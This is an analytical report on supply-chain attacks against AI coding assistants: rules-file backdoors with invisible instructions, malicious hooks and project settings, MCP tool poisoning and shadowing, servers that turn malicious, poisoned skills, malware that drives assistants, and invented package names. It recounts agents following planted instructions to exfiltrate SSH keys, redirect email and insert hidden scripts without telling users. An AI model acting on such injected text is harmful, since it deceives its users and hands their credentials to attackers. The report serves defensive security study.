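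Anthropic, OpenAI and Google declined to treat this as a vulnerability. Anthropic said that trusting a project includes trusting its future contents, and that teams should catch bad changes in code review. OpenAI worried that repeated prompts would lead people to approve them without reading. That concern is reasonable, but these settings rarely change once a project is established, so prompting after each change would produce few prompts. Cursor and Visual Studio Code already prompt users again when an MCP server's configuration changes.

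Codex now has a similar check for hooks. According to Datadog Security Labs, it records a fingerprint of each hook's definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed that exact version. The fingerprint doesn't cover scripts that the hook refers to, so an attacker could change a script without changing the definition. In Datadog's test, Codex also started a project's MCP server without this second review.

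### Hidden instructions in a rules file

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes the Rules File Backdoor, an attack on rules files that the security company Pillar Security named and published in March 2025. The attacker hides instructions in an ordinary-looking rules file by writing them with Unicode characters that don't appear on screen. A developer sees a few harmless lines about coding style, but the model also receives the hidden text.

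In Pillar's demonstration, the researchers used hidden text to instruct the assistant to add a script from an outside website to every web page it wrote, and not to mention the script. They presented the script as a security measure required by company policy. When they asked GitHub Copilot and Cursor for a simple web page, both added the script and did not mention it in their replies, as SC Media reports. If a developer published such a page, the attacker's script would run in every visitor's browser.

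Cursor and GitHub both replied that users are responsible for reviewing the code their assistants suggest. Review only partly addresses the problem. A careful reviewer could have caught the added script, which was visible in the finished page even though the instruction was not. But an attacker could ask for something subtler, such as a weak password check, and the reviewer would have no reason to suspect the rules file.

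The attack works only if the model follows the hidden instructions, and the demonstration used models that are now well over a year old. Newer models are better at resisting instructions from untrusted sources, but the pipeline attacks by Isbarov and colleagues still used rules files to get around that resistance. Showing hidden characters to the user, or removing them before the model reads the file, would be a more dependable defence than training, but it would not stop malicious rules written in plain text.

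### Project settings that ran commands in Claude Code

Donenfeld and Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, found three ways a project's settings could harm someone who opened the project in Claude Code. The attacks did not depend on the model's behavior.

They began with a hook that opened the calculator when a session started, a harmless stand-in for an attacker's program. Claude Code showed a prompt asking whether they trusted the folder, which mentioned executing files "with your permission". They accepted, expecting another prompt before any command ran, because Claude Code asked before running commands during a session. The calculator opened immediately. They reported this in July 2025, and Anthropic made the warning more explicit. Anthropic published an advisory in August, without a CVE.

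The new warning also covered MCP servers, so Donenfeld and Vanunu looked for a way around it. Claude Code has settings that let a team approve its MCP servers for everyone who copies the project. The researchers used these settings to approve a fake server. This time the command ran before they could answer the trust prompt, and the calculator appeared on top of it. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-59536, within 19 days of the report by making the servers wait for the user's approval.

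The last flaw exposed the user's Anthropic API key. A project could change the environment setting that controls where Claude Code sends its requests, directing them to the attacker's server. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key in plain text, before the user had answered the trust prompt.

A stolen key could also expose colleagues' work, because the keys in a team's workspace share file storage. Anthropic's service lets users download files that Claude creates, but not files they have uploaded, so the researchers asked Claude to copy an uploaded file and then downloaded the copy. Anthropic fixed the key leak (CVE-2026-21852) two months after the report.

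Two of the fixes ensured that nothing happens until the user agrees. The fix for hooks mainly changed what the user reads. This is less robust because a later redesign can undo it, as happened when Anthropic replaced the explicit warning with the general one that Adversa AI criticised.

In March 2026, Anthropic fixed another flaw of this type, CVE-2026-33068, in which a project's settings could skip the trust prompt. Adversa AI argues that Anthropic has repaired one setting at a time without reviewing which settings a project should control. Datadog's Git test supports that criticism because it relied on a different setting and appeared after all these fixes.

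### A file that Gemini CLI read before starting its sandbox

A build pipeline has nobody present to answer a trust prompt. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic's GitHub action skips the prompt and starts a project's MCP servers automatically, so a pull request that adds a server can run code on the runner. Until April 2026, Gemini CLI similarly trusted its working folder when it ran unattended, even if that folder contained a stranger's pull request.

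The dangerous file was a list of environment variables in the project's hidden Gemini folder. Gemini CLI can run its commands in a container, a type of sandbox. It starts the container with an operating-system command, and it used values from the file in that command without sanitizing them. An attacker could put a command in the file that would run on the runner itself before the sandbox existed.

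Novee Security's researchers reported the Gemini CLI flaw. Kovacs notes in *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* that the attack involved no prompt injection and no decision by the model. Neither a better-trained model nor a stronger sandbox would have made a difference.

Google published an advisory on a flaw in Gemini CLI on 24 April, with a CVSS score of 10.0, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). The advisory had no CVE at the time. CVE-2026-12537, which appeared on 24 June with the same score, describes the same flaw. Its record, the CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), cites only Google's April advisory and lists the same fixed versions, 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and 0.1.22 of the GitHub action.

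However, the April advisory, whose text is copied in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, includes a second weakness that the CVE description leaves out. In the mode that approves every action automatically, Gemini CLI ignored detailed limits on which commands the model could run, so a project that allowed only one harmless shell command in effect allowed all of them. An attacker could exploit this through prompt injection in an issue, without adding any files to the project. Version 0.39.1 fixes both weaknesses.

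Gemini CLI now requires unattended workflows to declare that they trust a folder before it loads the project's settings, so some existing workflows stopped loading their settings. Google tells projects that handle text from strangers to tighten their workflows before making the declaration. A maintainer might make the declaration without tightening the workflow, which would restore much of the original danger.

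### A Git hook inside a Cursor project

Git has its own hooks, which are scripts that run when someone saves a change or switches to another version of the project. Cloning a project doesn't normally copy its Git hooks, so a stranger can't easily send someone a working one. In the attack on Cursor, the attacker gets around this by storing a second Git repository, with its hook, as ordinary files inside the first.

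The Hacker News describes the steps, based on work by Novee Security:

1. A developer copies the project, opens it in Cursor and asks the agent to explain the code.
2. The agent reads the project's rules file, which tells it to go to the inner repository and switch to its main version.
3. Git runs the hook that the attacker attached to that event.

The hook then runs the attacker's code on the developer's machine, even though the developer asked only for an explanation and the agent ran only a common Git command. Assaf Levkovich, a researcher at Novee, says the root cause is a combination of Git features that becomes dangerous once an agent uses Git on its own, not a flaw in Cursor's core logic. But Cursor decides which commands its agent may run without asking, so it was in the best position to prevent the attack.

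Cursor's description of CVE-2026-26268 differs somewhat from Novee's. According to GCVE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026), an agent under an attacker's influence could write to Git settings that Cursor had not properly protected, and Git would then run the attacker's hook outside the sandbox. In Novee's version, the hook comes with the project and the agent only has to trigger it. Both versions require the model to follow malicious instructions, which the flaws in Claude Code and Gemini CLI do not.

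The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.1, and Cursor fixed it in version 2.5. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of the flaw in its February 2026 assessment, or of CVE-2026-12537 in its June assessment.

### Plugin updates that add a hook

Hooks can also arrive in a plugin, an installable bundle of extensions for an assistant. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which someone publishes a harmless plugin and later adds a malicious hook in an update. This resembles the attack on Mastra, in which the first version of easy-day-js was clean. In the paper's Claude Code example, an automatic update added three hooks to a plugin, and Claude Code loaded them without telling the user.

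Li and colleagues wrote 40 attacks with ten different aims, including stealing credentials, altering source code and spreading to neighbouring projects. They built a program to translate each attack into each assistant's hook format. They ran all 40 on 25 combinations of seven assistants and five AI models, for 1,000 runs. The test machines contained only fake files and credentials. A run counted as successful only if a separate check confirmed the attack's full intended effect.

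The attacks succeeded in 770 runs and partly succeeded in another 34.

| Assistant | Attacks that fully succeeded |
|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.5% |
| WorkBuddy | 90.8% |
| OpenCode | 90.6% |
| OpenClaw | 81.9% |
| OpenHarness | 71.7% |
| Codex | 65.0% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% |

Attempts to gain extra privileges succeeded about 94% of the time on average, but attempts to set up remote control succeeded only 42% of the time because network restrictions often blocked them. Attacks on Claude Code had a lower overall success rate, partly because nearly all of those that tried to alter source code or survive a restart failed.

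Changing the model had little effect on the results for Claude Code, Codex or OpenClaw, as one would expect if the harness runs hooks without involving the model. The results varied more for the other assistants, probably because some hooks run only when the model uses a particular tool, and models differ in how often they use it.

The study is better evidence of what a hook can do once it runs than of how easily an attacker can get one installed. Its percentages don't show how likely a user is to suffer such an attack, because Li and colleagues assumed that the victim had already installed the plugin and received the update, and they didn't measure how often either happens. The result for Codex is also hard to reconcile with the hook review that Datadog Security Labs describes, though Li and colleagues may have tested an older version or approved the hooks beforehand.

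The researchers also tested whether scanners could detect the malicious plugins. The antivirus program Microsoft Defender detected none of the 40. The code scanner Semgrep, using general rules, found 19, and a scanner the researchers wrote for hooks found 20. Together, the three found only 21. None raised a false alarm on 40 harmless plugins, but those were simple examples made for the test. Semgrep and the researchers' scanner might do better with more rules, but Defender's result suggests that ordinary antivirus software offers little protection against such plugins.

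### Malware that uses the assistant

An attacker who gets malware onto a machine can also use the assistant installed there. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of build tools, on npm. The install script stole some credentials directly. It also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, started any it found with approval prompts turned off, and instructed them to search the machine for files likely to contain secrets.

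The assistants gave the malware no new permissions, because it already ran under the developer's account. The Hacker News reports that Cursor made a similar argument about a flaw that let any installed extension read the login tokens and API keys Cursor stores on the machine. Cursor replied that an extension with access to local files could also take data from many other applications.

The assistants made the search more flexible. A conventional credential thief such as Shai-Hulud searches a list of locations and misses anything stored elsewhere. An assistant can work from a general description and recognise a promising file in an unexpected folder. Its activity may also attract less attention, since it normally reads large numbers of files.

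The disadvantage for the attacker is that the malware needs a suitable assistant on the machine and a model that follows its instructions. Some assistants refused the Nx malware's request, but the malware still had whatever its ordinary code had collected, so the refusals limited the theft without preventing it.

SANDWORM_MODE, an npm worm discovered in February 2026, registered a rogue MCP server with the assistants it found. Such a server can pass hidden instructions to the model in later sessions, while the developer is using the assistant for something else, so the malware doesn't have to make a suspicious request as soon as it arrives. The attack still depends on the model following the instructions.

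Li and colleagues measured how much that dependence reduced the attack's success in a separate test on Claude Code, using a DeepSeek model. They took 50 malicious tasks originally written as hidden instructions in MCP tool descriptions. Of these, 46 succeeded when a hook carried out the task directly, compared with 28 when a hook only gave the instructions to the model.

They attribute the gap to the extra step of persuading the model, but that explains only part of it. In 12 of the 22 failures, the hook never ran, so the model had nothing to refuse. When the hook did run, the model carried out the task in 28 of 38 cases (about 74%), so refusals and other model errors can account for at most ten failures. The test used only one model, and others may refuse much more often.

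Other malware in 2026 bypassed the model by writing itself into the assistant's startup settings. Datadog Security Labs mentions three malicious npm packages that added a startup hook for Claude Code, which ran the attackers' code each time someone reopened an affected project. Similar malware can also come from well-known products. In April 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Bitwarden's command-line password manager on npm.

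These attackers used the assistant mainly to stay on the machine. Ordinary malware can also restart itself, but security software has monitored the usual startup locations for years and is much less likely to check an assistant's settings. A hook stored in a project can also spread to colleagues if the developer commits the settings file without noticing the change. Deleting the malicious package may leave the hook in place, so anyone cleaning up has to check the assistant's settings in every project on the machine.

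## Connectors and skills from outside authors

Developers also add outside text and code to their assistants on purpose, through MCP servers and skills. Anyone can publish either, and the user usually approves it once and then stops thinking about it.

### How an agent learns about its tools

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can run on the user's machine or online. The program that connects to it, such as Claude Code or Cursor, is called the client. Under the MCP specification, the client requests a list of the server's tools. Each entry has a name, usually a plain-language description, and a definition of the inputs the tool accepts. The client adds these entries to the model's context with the user's request. If the model selects a tool, the client sends the tool's name and inputs to the server and returns the result to the model.

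The model therefore reads the description of every available tool, including tools it never uses. The server's author writes those descriptions, and the model has little other information about what each tool is for. Under the specification, clients are to distrust a tool's "annotations", optional hints about its behaviour, unless they trust the server. But the description is a separate field, and a client can't simply discard it, because the model needs it to choose a tool.

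The specification also recommends letting a person refuse any call, but this helps only when the harmful call looks wrong.

### Poisoned descriptions

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gave the name "tool poisoning" to attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description. Its researchers built a tool that added two numbers and connected it to Cursor. The description told the model to first read Cursor's MCP settings and the user's private SSH key, then pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. The agent did so. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.

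That attack worked through a call to the malicious tool, but another of the researchers' experiments didn't require one. They connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server. The description of the malicious server's adding tool claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, it used the trusted email tool to send the message to the attacker instead. A user checking the log would have seen only the trusted email tool, with the wrong recipient among its inputs.

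Invariant Labs calls this second attack shadowing. Willison treats it as a case of the "confused deputy", an old term for a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong person. The email server carried out the agent's request correctly, so a fault in the server's code would not explain the theft.

These experiments date from April 2025, and newer models resist injected instructions better. A later academic benchmark, MCPTox, tested tool poisoning on 45 real MCP servers. PolicyLayer's *Tool Poisoning in MCP Definitions* reports that 72.8% of the attacks succeeded against the most vulnerable model, which is a poor guide to how a typical model would perform. Criminals have still adopted the technique, as SANDWORM_MODE's rogue server showed.

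### Servers that turn malicious after approval

A server's author can change its descriptions and code after a user has read and approved them. The best-known example is postmark-mcp, an npm package that let AI assistants send email through the mail service Postmark. Postmark had put the code for its MCP server on GitHub but says it had never published it on npm, so the name was free. Someone copied the code and published it there.

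Koi, which discovered the attack, found that the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address belonging to the package's developer. The copied emails could have included passwords, invoices and confidential documents. The tool made the copies without the model's involvement. The model called the tool to send an email, and the tool reported success. Koi says nothing else changed in that version, so a client that checked for altered tool descriptions wouldn't have detected the attack.

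The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and added the malicious line two days later. The fifteen clean versions before that change therefore covered only two days. These dates don't support Koi's account of the attack as a slow betrayal of users who had relied on the package for months.

Koi's estimate of the damage is also shaky. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those as an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day:

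1,500 × 20% = 300 organisations

300 × 10 to 50 = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Koi admits that this is guesswork. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, some of them before the malicious version existed. As with Cline, downloads overstate the number of users, so the true number of victims could be far below 300. The developer deleted the package from npm, but this didn't help the victims, because installed copies kept forwarding mail. Impersonation of this kind has continued. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a June 2026 npm package that took a name close to that of the official MCP server for PostgreSQL databases and sent details of the machine to its author when installed.

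The operator of an online server can change it without publishing a new version. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that Pillar Security found in August 2026. The server offered two working tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. It counted each client's calls and, after the third, began returning different tool descriptions, with instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and command history and to hide this from the user. Someone who tried each tool once before approving the server would have seen only the harmless version.

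The specification forbids servers from changing their list of tools as a side effect of other requests. A malicious server can ignore that rule, so the client has to check for changes. Both Invariant Labs and Fogel recommend that clients fingerprint tool definitions, much as Codex does with hooks, and ask for the user's approval again after any change. This would catch Deadbugz but not postmark-mcp, where the change was in the code.

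Deadbugz doesn't seem to have spread far. One GitHub account opened 23 pull requests in 74 minutes, most of them adding the server to the MCP settings of unrelated AI projects. Maintainers had merged none of them when Fogel reviewed them. The account had also published the server's source code, which is unusual for someone trying to steal credentials, but the instructions to steal them were real.

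### Honest connectors with a flaw

Some clients can start only local MCP servers. The npm package mcp-remote lets them use online ones by running locally and passing messages between the client and the server. In 2025, the security company JFrog found that a malicious server could run commands on the user's machine through mcp-remote. If an online server requires the user to log in, it sends mcp-remote a login address to open. MCPowered explains that this address reached the system shell, so an attacker could hide a command in it.

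The mcp-remote flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a CVSS score of 9.6. AI Shield Daily (2026) reports more than 437,000 downloads of the package, which Cloudflare, Hugging Face and Auth0 had recommended in their instructions. An attacker needed the victim to connect to a hostile server, so most of those downloads were never in immediate danger. The attack took effect during connection setup, before the model had read any tool descriptions. The bug was conventional, and updating mcp-remote protected users from it.

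A connector can also pass on poisoned content when neither its makers nor its code is malicious. Context7, a popular MCP server from the company Upstash, supplies coding assistants with up-to-date documentation for programming libraries. Anyone could register a library and attach "custom rules", meant to advise AI assistants on using it. Context7 delivered these rules alongside the documentation without filtering them. In early 2026, the security company Noma showed that an attacker could put malicious instructions in the rules, a flaw it called ContextCrush. In Noma's demonstration, a developer's assistant requested documentation, then followed the malicious rules by collecting secrets from the project, sending them to the attacker and deleting files.

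Upstash fixed the flaw soon after Noma reported it. The attack resembles prompt injection through a web page, except that the injected text came from a source the developer had chosen to trust and arrived in a field meant for instructions. A check of Context7's identity, code or tool descriptions would have found nothing wrong.

### OX Security and the local launch method

An MCP client starts a local server by running the command in the client's settings. The two then exchange messages through the server's standard input and output, a method called stdio. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, describes stdio as a critical flaw in the protocol, which Anthropic created.

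The complaint is that Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that most MCP products rely on, will run any command they receive, even if it doesn't start an MCP server. This is harmless when a developer writes the command into the program, but dangerous when the application lets a stranger supply it.

OX Security found many applications that let an attacker supply the command used to start an MCP server. LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, gave a session token to anyone who requested one, and the token was enough to submit a new server command. OX Security found 915 copies of LangFlow open to the internet. Letta AI's website offered users only online MCP servers, but its backend still accepted stdio servers if someone altered the request. In the editor Windsurf, a prompt injection could make the agent add a malicious entry to its own MCP settings, which Windsurf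 then ran without asking the user. OX Security ran commands on six companies' live services. It also submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it.

The headline figures are much weaker evidence than these cases. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that strongly supports OX Security, says the company confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains that the figure of 200,000 is an extrapolation from those, so OX Security observed less than 4% of the total. The claim of more than 150 million downloads probably counts many installations twice. flyingpenguin lists 73 million for Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for a framework called FastMCP, which add up to 152 million, but LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the SDK. The total also includes programs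 that never take commands from strangers.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol. According to flyingpenguin, it told OX Security that "this design does represent a secure default". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes another reply, in which Anthropic rejected the report because an attack needs "explicit user permission for the file change". OX Security relayed both statements, and Anthropic didn't respond to VentureBeat. The second reply makes sense for a coding assistant that asks before editing its settings, but it doesn't apply to LangFlow, where nobody was there to give permission.

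The protocol's maintainers explain the reasoning more fully in the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*. A malicious local server can already run any code because the user has started it. The stdio method is "not a sandbox", and users who want to isolate a server must do so separately. ARMO, a security company, defends this view with a comparison to Git hooks. Git is supposed to run hooks, and a vulnerability exists only where an outsider can plant one. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, also considers the finding narrower than its headline suggests.

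ARMO is right that the flaw lies in LangFlow, which let strangers choose which program to run, and not in the function that starts programs, since that is its purpose. But so many products made the same mistake that the SDK's design is partly to blame. OX Security had suggested a setting that developers would have to switch on before the SDK accepted arbitrary commands. It wouldn't have stopped a determined developer, but it would have warned others of the danger with little extra effort.

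OX Security also proposes a list of permitted commands, but this looks less useful given its own findings. The AI tool Flowise already had such a list, and OX Security got around it in one step because one of the permitted programs can run other commands.

If the behaviour is intended, no new version of the protocol will make users safe, and each application has to find and fix its own mistake. OX Security's list of ten affected products showed three as patched when it was published. An MCP settings file has to be treated as executable code, and so does a listing in an MCP registry, because a listing for a local server works much like an installer. Most registries evidently didn't check what they listed. After OX Security's report, Anthropic added advice to use stdio connections with caution.

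### Skills that teach by bad example

A skill needs no server; when a user's request matches the skill, the agent loads its main text file, which often includes sample code, into the model's context and uses it to do the task. A crude attack would be to add an instruction to this file, such as one to upload every document the agent edits, but well-trained models often refuse to follow such instructions.

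Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, tried a subtler attack that puts malicious code inside a skill's worked examples and configuration templates. A skill for processing PDF files, for instance, might contain a sample function that extracts the text and also sends the machine's environment variables to an outside address, under a comment about logging. The skill contains no instruction to steal data, but the agent uses the example as a model for its own code, copies the malicious part and runs it.

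The researchers wrote 81 such skills by hand and used Claude Opus 4.6 to expand them to 1,070. They tested all of them on eight combinations of four agent frameworks and five models, each time asking the agent to process a file with the skill. They report "bypass rates" of 11.6% to 33.5%, counting a bypass whenever the agent either wrote the malicious code or ran it. The two outcomes are worth separating because code that the agent writes but doesn't run has done no harm yet, though a developer might run it later.

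| Framework and model | Wrote the code only | Ran the code | Bypass rate | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 2.3% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 14.4% | 2.4% | 16.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.2% | 13.3% | 20.5% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 10.7% | 22.0% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 6.4% | 27.1% | 33.5% | 10.1% |
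| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.5% | 25.5% | 27.0% | 64.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 3.8% | 11.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8% | 4.2% | 14.0% | 6.5% |

Codex's bypass rate, the lowest reported, is misleading because most of its runs crashed or timed out, and the study counts those as failed attacks. Among the 417 Codex runs that finished, the bypass rate was about 30%. MiniMax-M2.5 on OpenHands ran the malicious code in about 72% of its completed runs.

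Qu and colleagues tested plain instructions to carry out the same kind of attack, but only on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the best-defended combination. The attack code ran in 0% of those tests, compared with 2.3% (25 of the 1,070 skills) for the hidden method on the same combination. The hidden method did better, but by far less than the difference between 0% and 33.5%. It is unknown how the plain instructions would have done against the weaker combinations.

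In the same study, Sonnet 4.6 ran the malicious code more than four times as often on OpenHands, which leaves safety to the model, as on Claude Code, which has its own permission checks. This is evidence against the study's further conclusion that a well-trained model hardly needs the framework's protection. The two frameworks differ in other ways too, so the checks may not explain the whole difference, but a user would be unwise to drop them because of the study's conclusion.

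The attacks that worked best looked like routine set-up. Only one of the 1,070 skills got all three models on Claude Code to run its code. That skill contained a nine-line script that set Python's package installer to fetch packages from the attacker's registry as well as the usual one. Codex, in its fully automatic mode, created similar settings files without breaking its sandbox rules, because a project's folder is a normal place for them. The files remain after the session ends, so later installations may bring in the attacker's packages.

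An automatic scanner caught 90.7% of the malicious skills. Of the 99 it missed, 27 also got past a model. The study assumes the agent has already loaded the malicious skill, and doesn't measure how often users would install one. According to the study, one marketplace has more than 630,000 skills and no compulsory security review, so an attacker would at least have no trouble publishing a malicious skill there.

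### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Criminals have already uploaded hundreds of such skills to one marketplace, mostly using cruder methods. ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, the agent that the attacker installed through Cline. In February 2026, Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious, about 12%. It linked 335 of these to a single campaign. The attackers presented the skills as tools for things like cryptocurrency trading, and the instructions told users to install a fake "prerequisite" first. On Macs, this was a program that steals passwords. The instructions were often meant to trick the person reading them rather than the model.

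Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second directory that month and found critical security problems in 534, or 13.4%. This figure isn't comparable to Koi's 12%, because it includes skills that were merely careless, for example with passwords. When Snyk's staff checked suspicious skills by hand, they confirmed malicious content in 76, or about 2% of all the skills scanned.

Part of the gap between Koi's count of 341 and Snyk's 76 may come from timing, since ClawHub was removing skills as researchers reported them. Snyk's sample also covered another site, and Koi could count skills in bulk once it recognised the campaign behind them. The surveys show that one group could upload hundreds of malicious skills before anyone stopped it, but neither shows how many people installed one.

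### When the connector is someone else's service

Many companies connect their data to AI products that run entirely on the supplier's computers. Drift, a chat product from Salesloft, used AI to talk to visitors on its customers' websites. It passed sales leads to each customer's account at Salesforce, where companies keep records of their clients. To do this, Drift held for each account an access token that worked without a password or a second login step.

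In August 2025, attackers stole these tokens and used them for about ten days to copy data out of Salesforce. Google's threat researchers estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organisations, including several large security companies. The attackers searched the stolen records for cloud keys and passwords, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. Salesloft's investigation later found that the intruders had access to its GitHub account from March to June, and then reached the Drift cloud systems that held the tokens.

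The attackers didn't tamper with Drift's software or deceive its AI. Customers had no package to inspect or update to refuse, and the requests Salesforce received came from an application they had approved. Customers could have limited the loss beforehand by giving Drift access to fewer records. Once the theft began, they depended on Salesloft and Salesforce to notice it and cancel the tokens, which the two companies did on 20 August. Online MCP servers often hold the same kind of token for their users' email, files and code.

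## Packages that AI agents are led to install

Coding agents routinely add packages to projects, often without anyone checking the names. An agent can install a malicious package if it invents a name that an attacker has registered, or if it follows text that directs it to the package. Researchers have demonstrated both, but there is little evidence of real harm. In the best-documented case, an agent helped to add a malicious package to a real project. Nobody appears to have documented a victim of an attack that used an invented name.

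### How often models invent package names

A language model writes package names by predicting likely text, so it sometimes produces plausible names for packages that don't exist. Installing one normally fails. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name on npm or PyPI, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask models thousands of programming questions, collect the names they invent and publish malware under them. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term for this attack, "slopsquatting", to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

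The standard measurement of how often models invent package names comes from a study by Spracklen and colleagues, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The study collected 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which came from only one model. When the researchers took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did.

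In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected one answer per question, 199,840 in total.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
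| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

All five rates are below the 2024 commercial average, but that may only reflect more careful counting. Churilov checked each name against the live registries and didn't count correct code in which a module has a different name from the package that contains it. These and other corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. With the earlier method, which used the 2024 study's lists of packages, the same answers give rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. Those lists were out of date by 2026, which inflates these rates a little. Even so, the results give little reason to think that commercial models improved much in two years.

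The 21.7% figure for open models is an average across many models, while DeepSeek's 4.80% is the rate for one of the strongest, so comparing them may overstate the improvement. Small open models still do badly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named.

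Churilov's figures could be too low for current use because the questions have been public since January 2025, and the newer models may have seen them in training. The figures could also be too high, since two of the five models are cheaper ones that their makers sell alongside stronger models, and all five date from March 2026 or earlier.

### Agents that can search a registry

The models Churilov tested answered from memory, while an agent can look up a package before installing it. In the study of inference-time defences, retrieval, which gives a model relevant information before it answers, reduced the share of invented packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Even with retrieval, weak models still invent packages more often than stronger models do without any help.

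*Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring agents at work. The study tested skills that make models invent more package names, with an ordinary skill as a control. With the ordinary skill, agents tried to install a non-existent package in 3.3% of cases in Claude Code and about 1.1% in OpenCode and OpenHands. The study's default model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, so the 3.3% is weak evidence of how often this happens when Claude Code runs Anthropic's models. These rates also count cases, not package mentions, so they can't be compared directly with Churilov's.

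A registry search reveals that a model has invented a package name, but only until an attacker registers that name. After that, the search finds a package with the right name and probably a convincing description. The agent would have to check something else, such as the package's age or publisher, to notice the problem.

### From one suggestion to many

A rate of 4% or 5% sounds small, but a project may need dozens of packages. If a model invents each suggested package with probability p, and the suggestions are independent, the chance of at least one invented name in n suggestions is:

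1 − (1 − p)^n

At GPT-5.4-mini's rate of 5.02%, the chance of at least one occurrence in ten suggestions is 1 − 0.9498^10, or about 40%. The table shows this chance for the lowest and highest rates Churilov found.

| Packages suggested | p = 3.63% | p = 5.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 23% |
| 10 | 31% | 40% |
| 20 | 52% | 64% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |

The independence assumption is unrealistic because invented names cluster in certain kinds of task, and a model that invents a name once in a project is likely to use it again. A developer in an obscure field may see several invented names, while one who uses popular packages may never see any. The chance that a typical project encounters one is therefore probably lower than the table shows.

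An invented name is harmless until someone registers it. Churilov found that outsiders registered about 1% of the invented names within roughly six months. If common and rare names are equally likely to be registered, the chance that ten suggestions include an invented name that someone has registered is about 0.5%, compared with 40% for any invented name. Most of those registrations may also be harmless.

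### Why repeated names matter more than the average

An attacker has to register specific package names, so the names a model invents are useful mainly when the model repeats them. If a model invented a different name every time, each malicious package would catch at most one victim, however often the model invented names. A model that invented names much less often but kept repeating the same ten would be far more useful to an attacker, who could easily register all ten. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a strategy in which the attacker monitors the output of popular models and registers the invented names that come up most often.

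In Churilov's data, the five models invented 2,282 different package names, including 104 that all five invented. Those 104 are less than 5% of the names but account for about 42% of the mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could therefore reach users of several companies' models. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale costs about $1,160 in model fees.

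Registries already block some of the names. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm reserves some groups of names for the organisations that own them. An outsider could have registered 53 of the 127 shared names in an earlier version of Churilov's list, according to reviews by PyPI's security team and the security company Socket.

### Who has registered invented names

Churilov accidentally made the list of shared names public on 30 April 2026, and it stayed online until November, so attackers could have read it. Outsiders registered one of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 names that nobody had published, about 1% of each group. This comparison could reliably detect only an increase to about 10% or more, so publishing such a list might still raise the risk considerably.

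Of the 25 registered names, one had carried malware, which npm removed. Two packages were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. The malware is the closest example in these data to a real attack, but whoever uploaded it may not have got the name from a model, and there is no evidence that an agent installed it.

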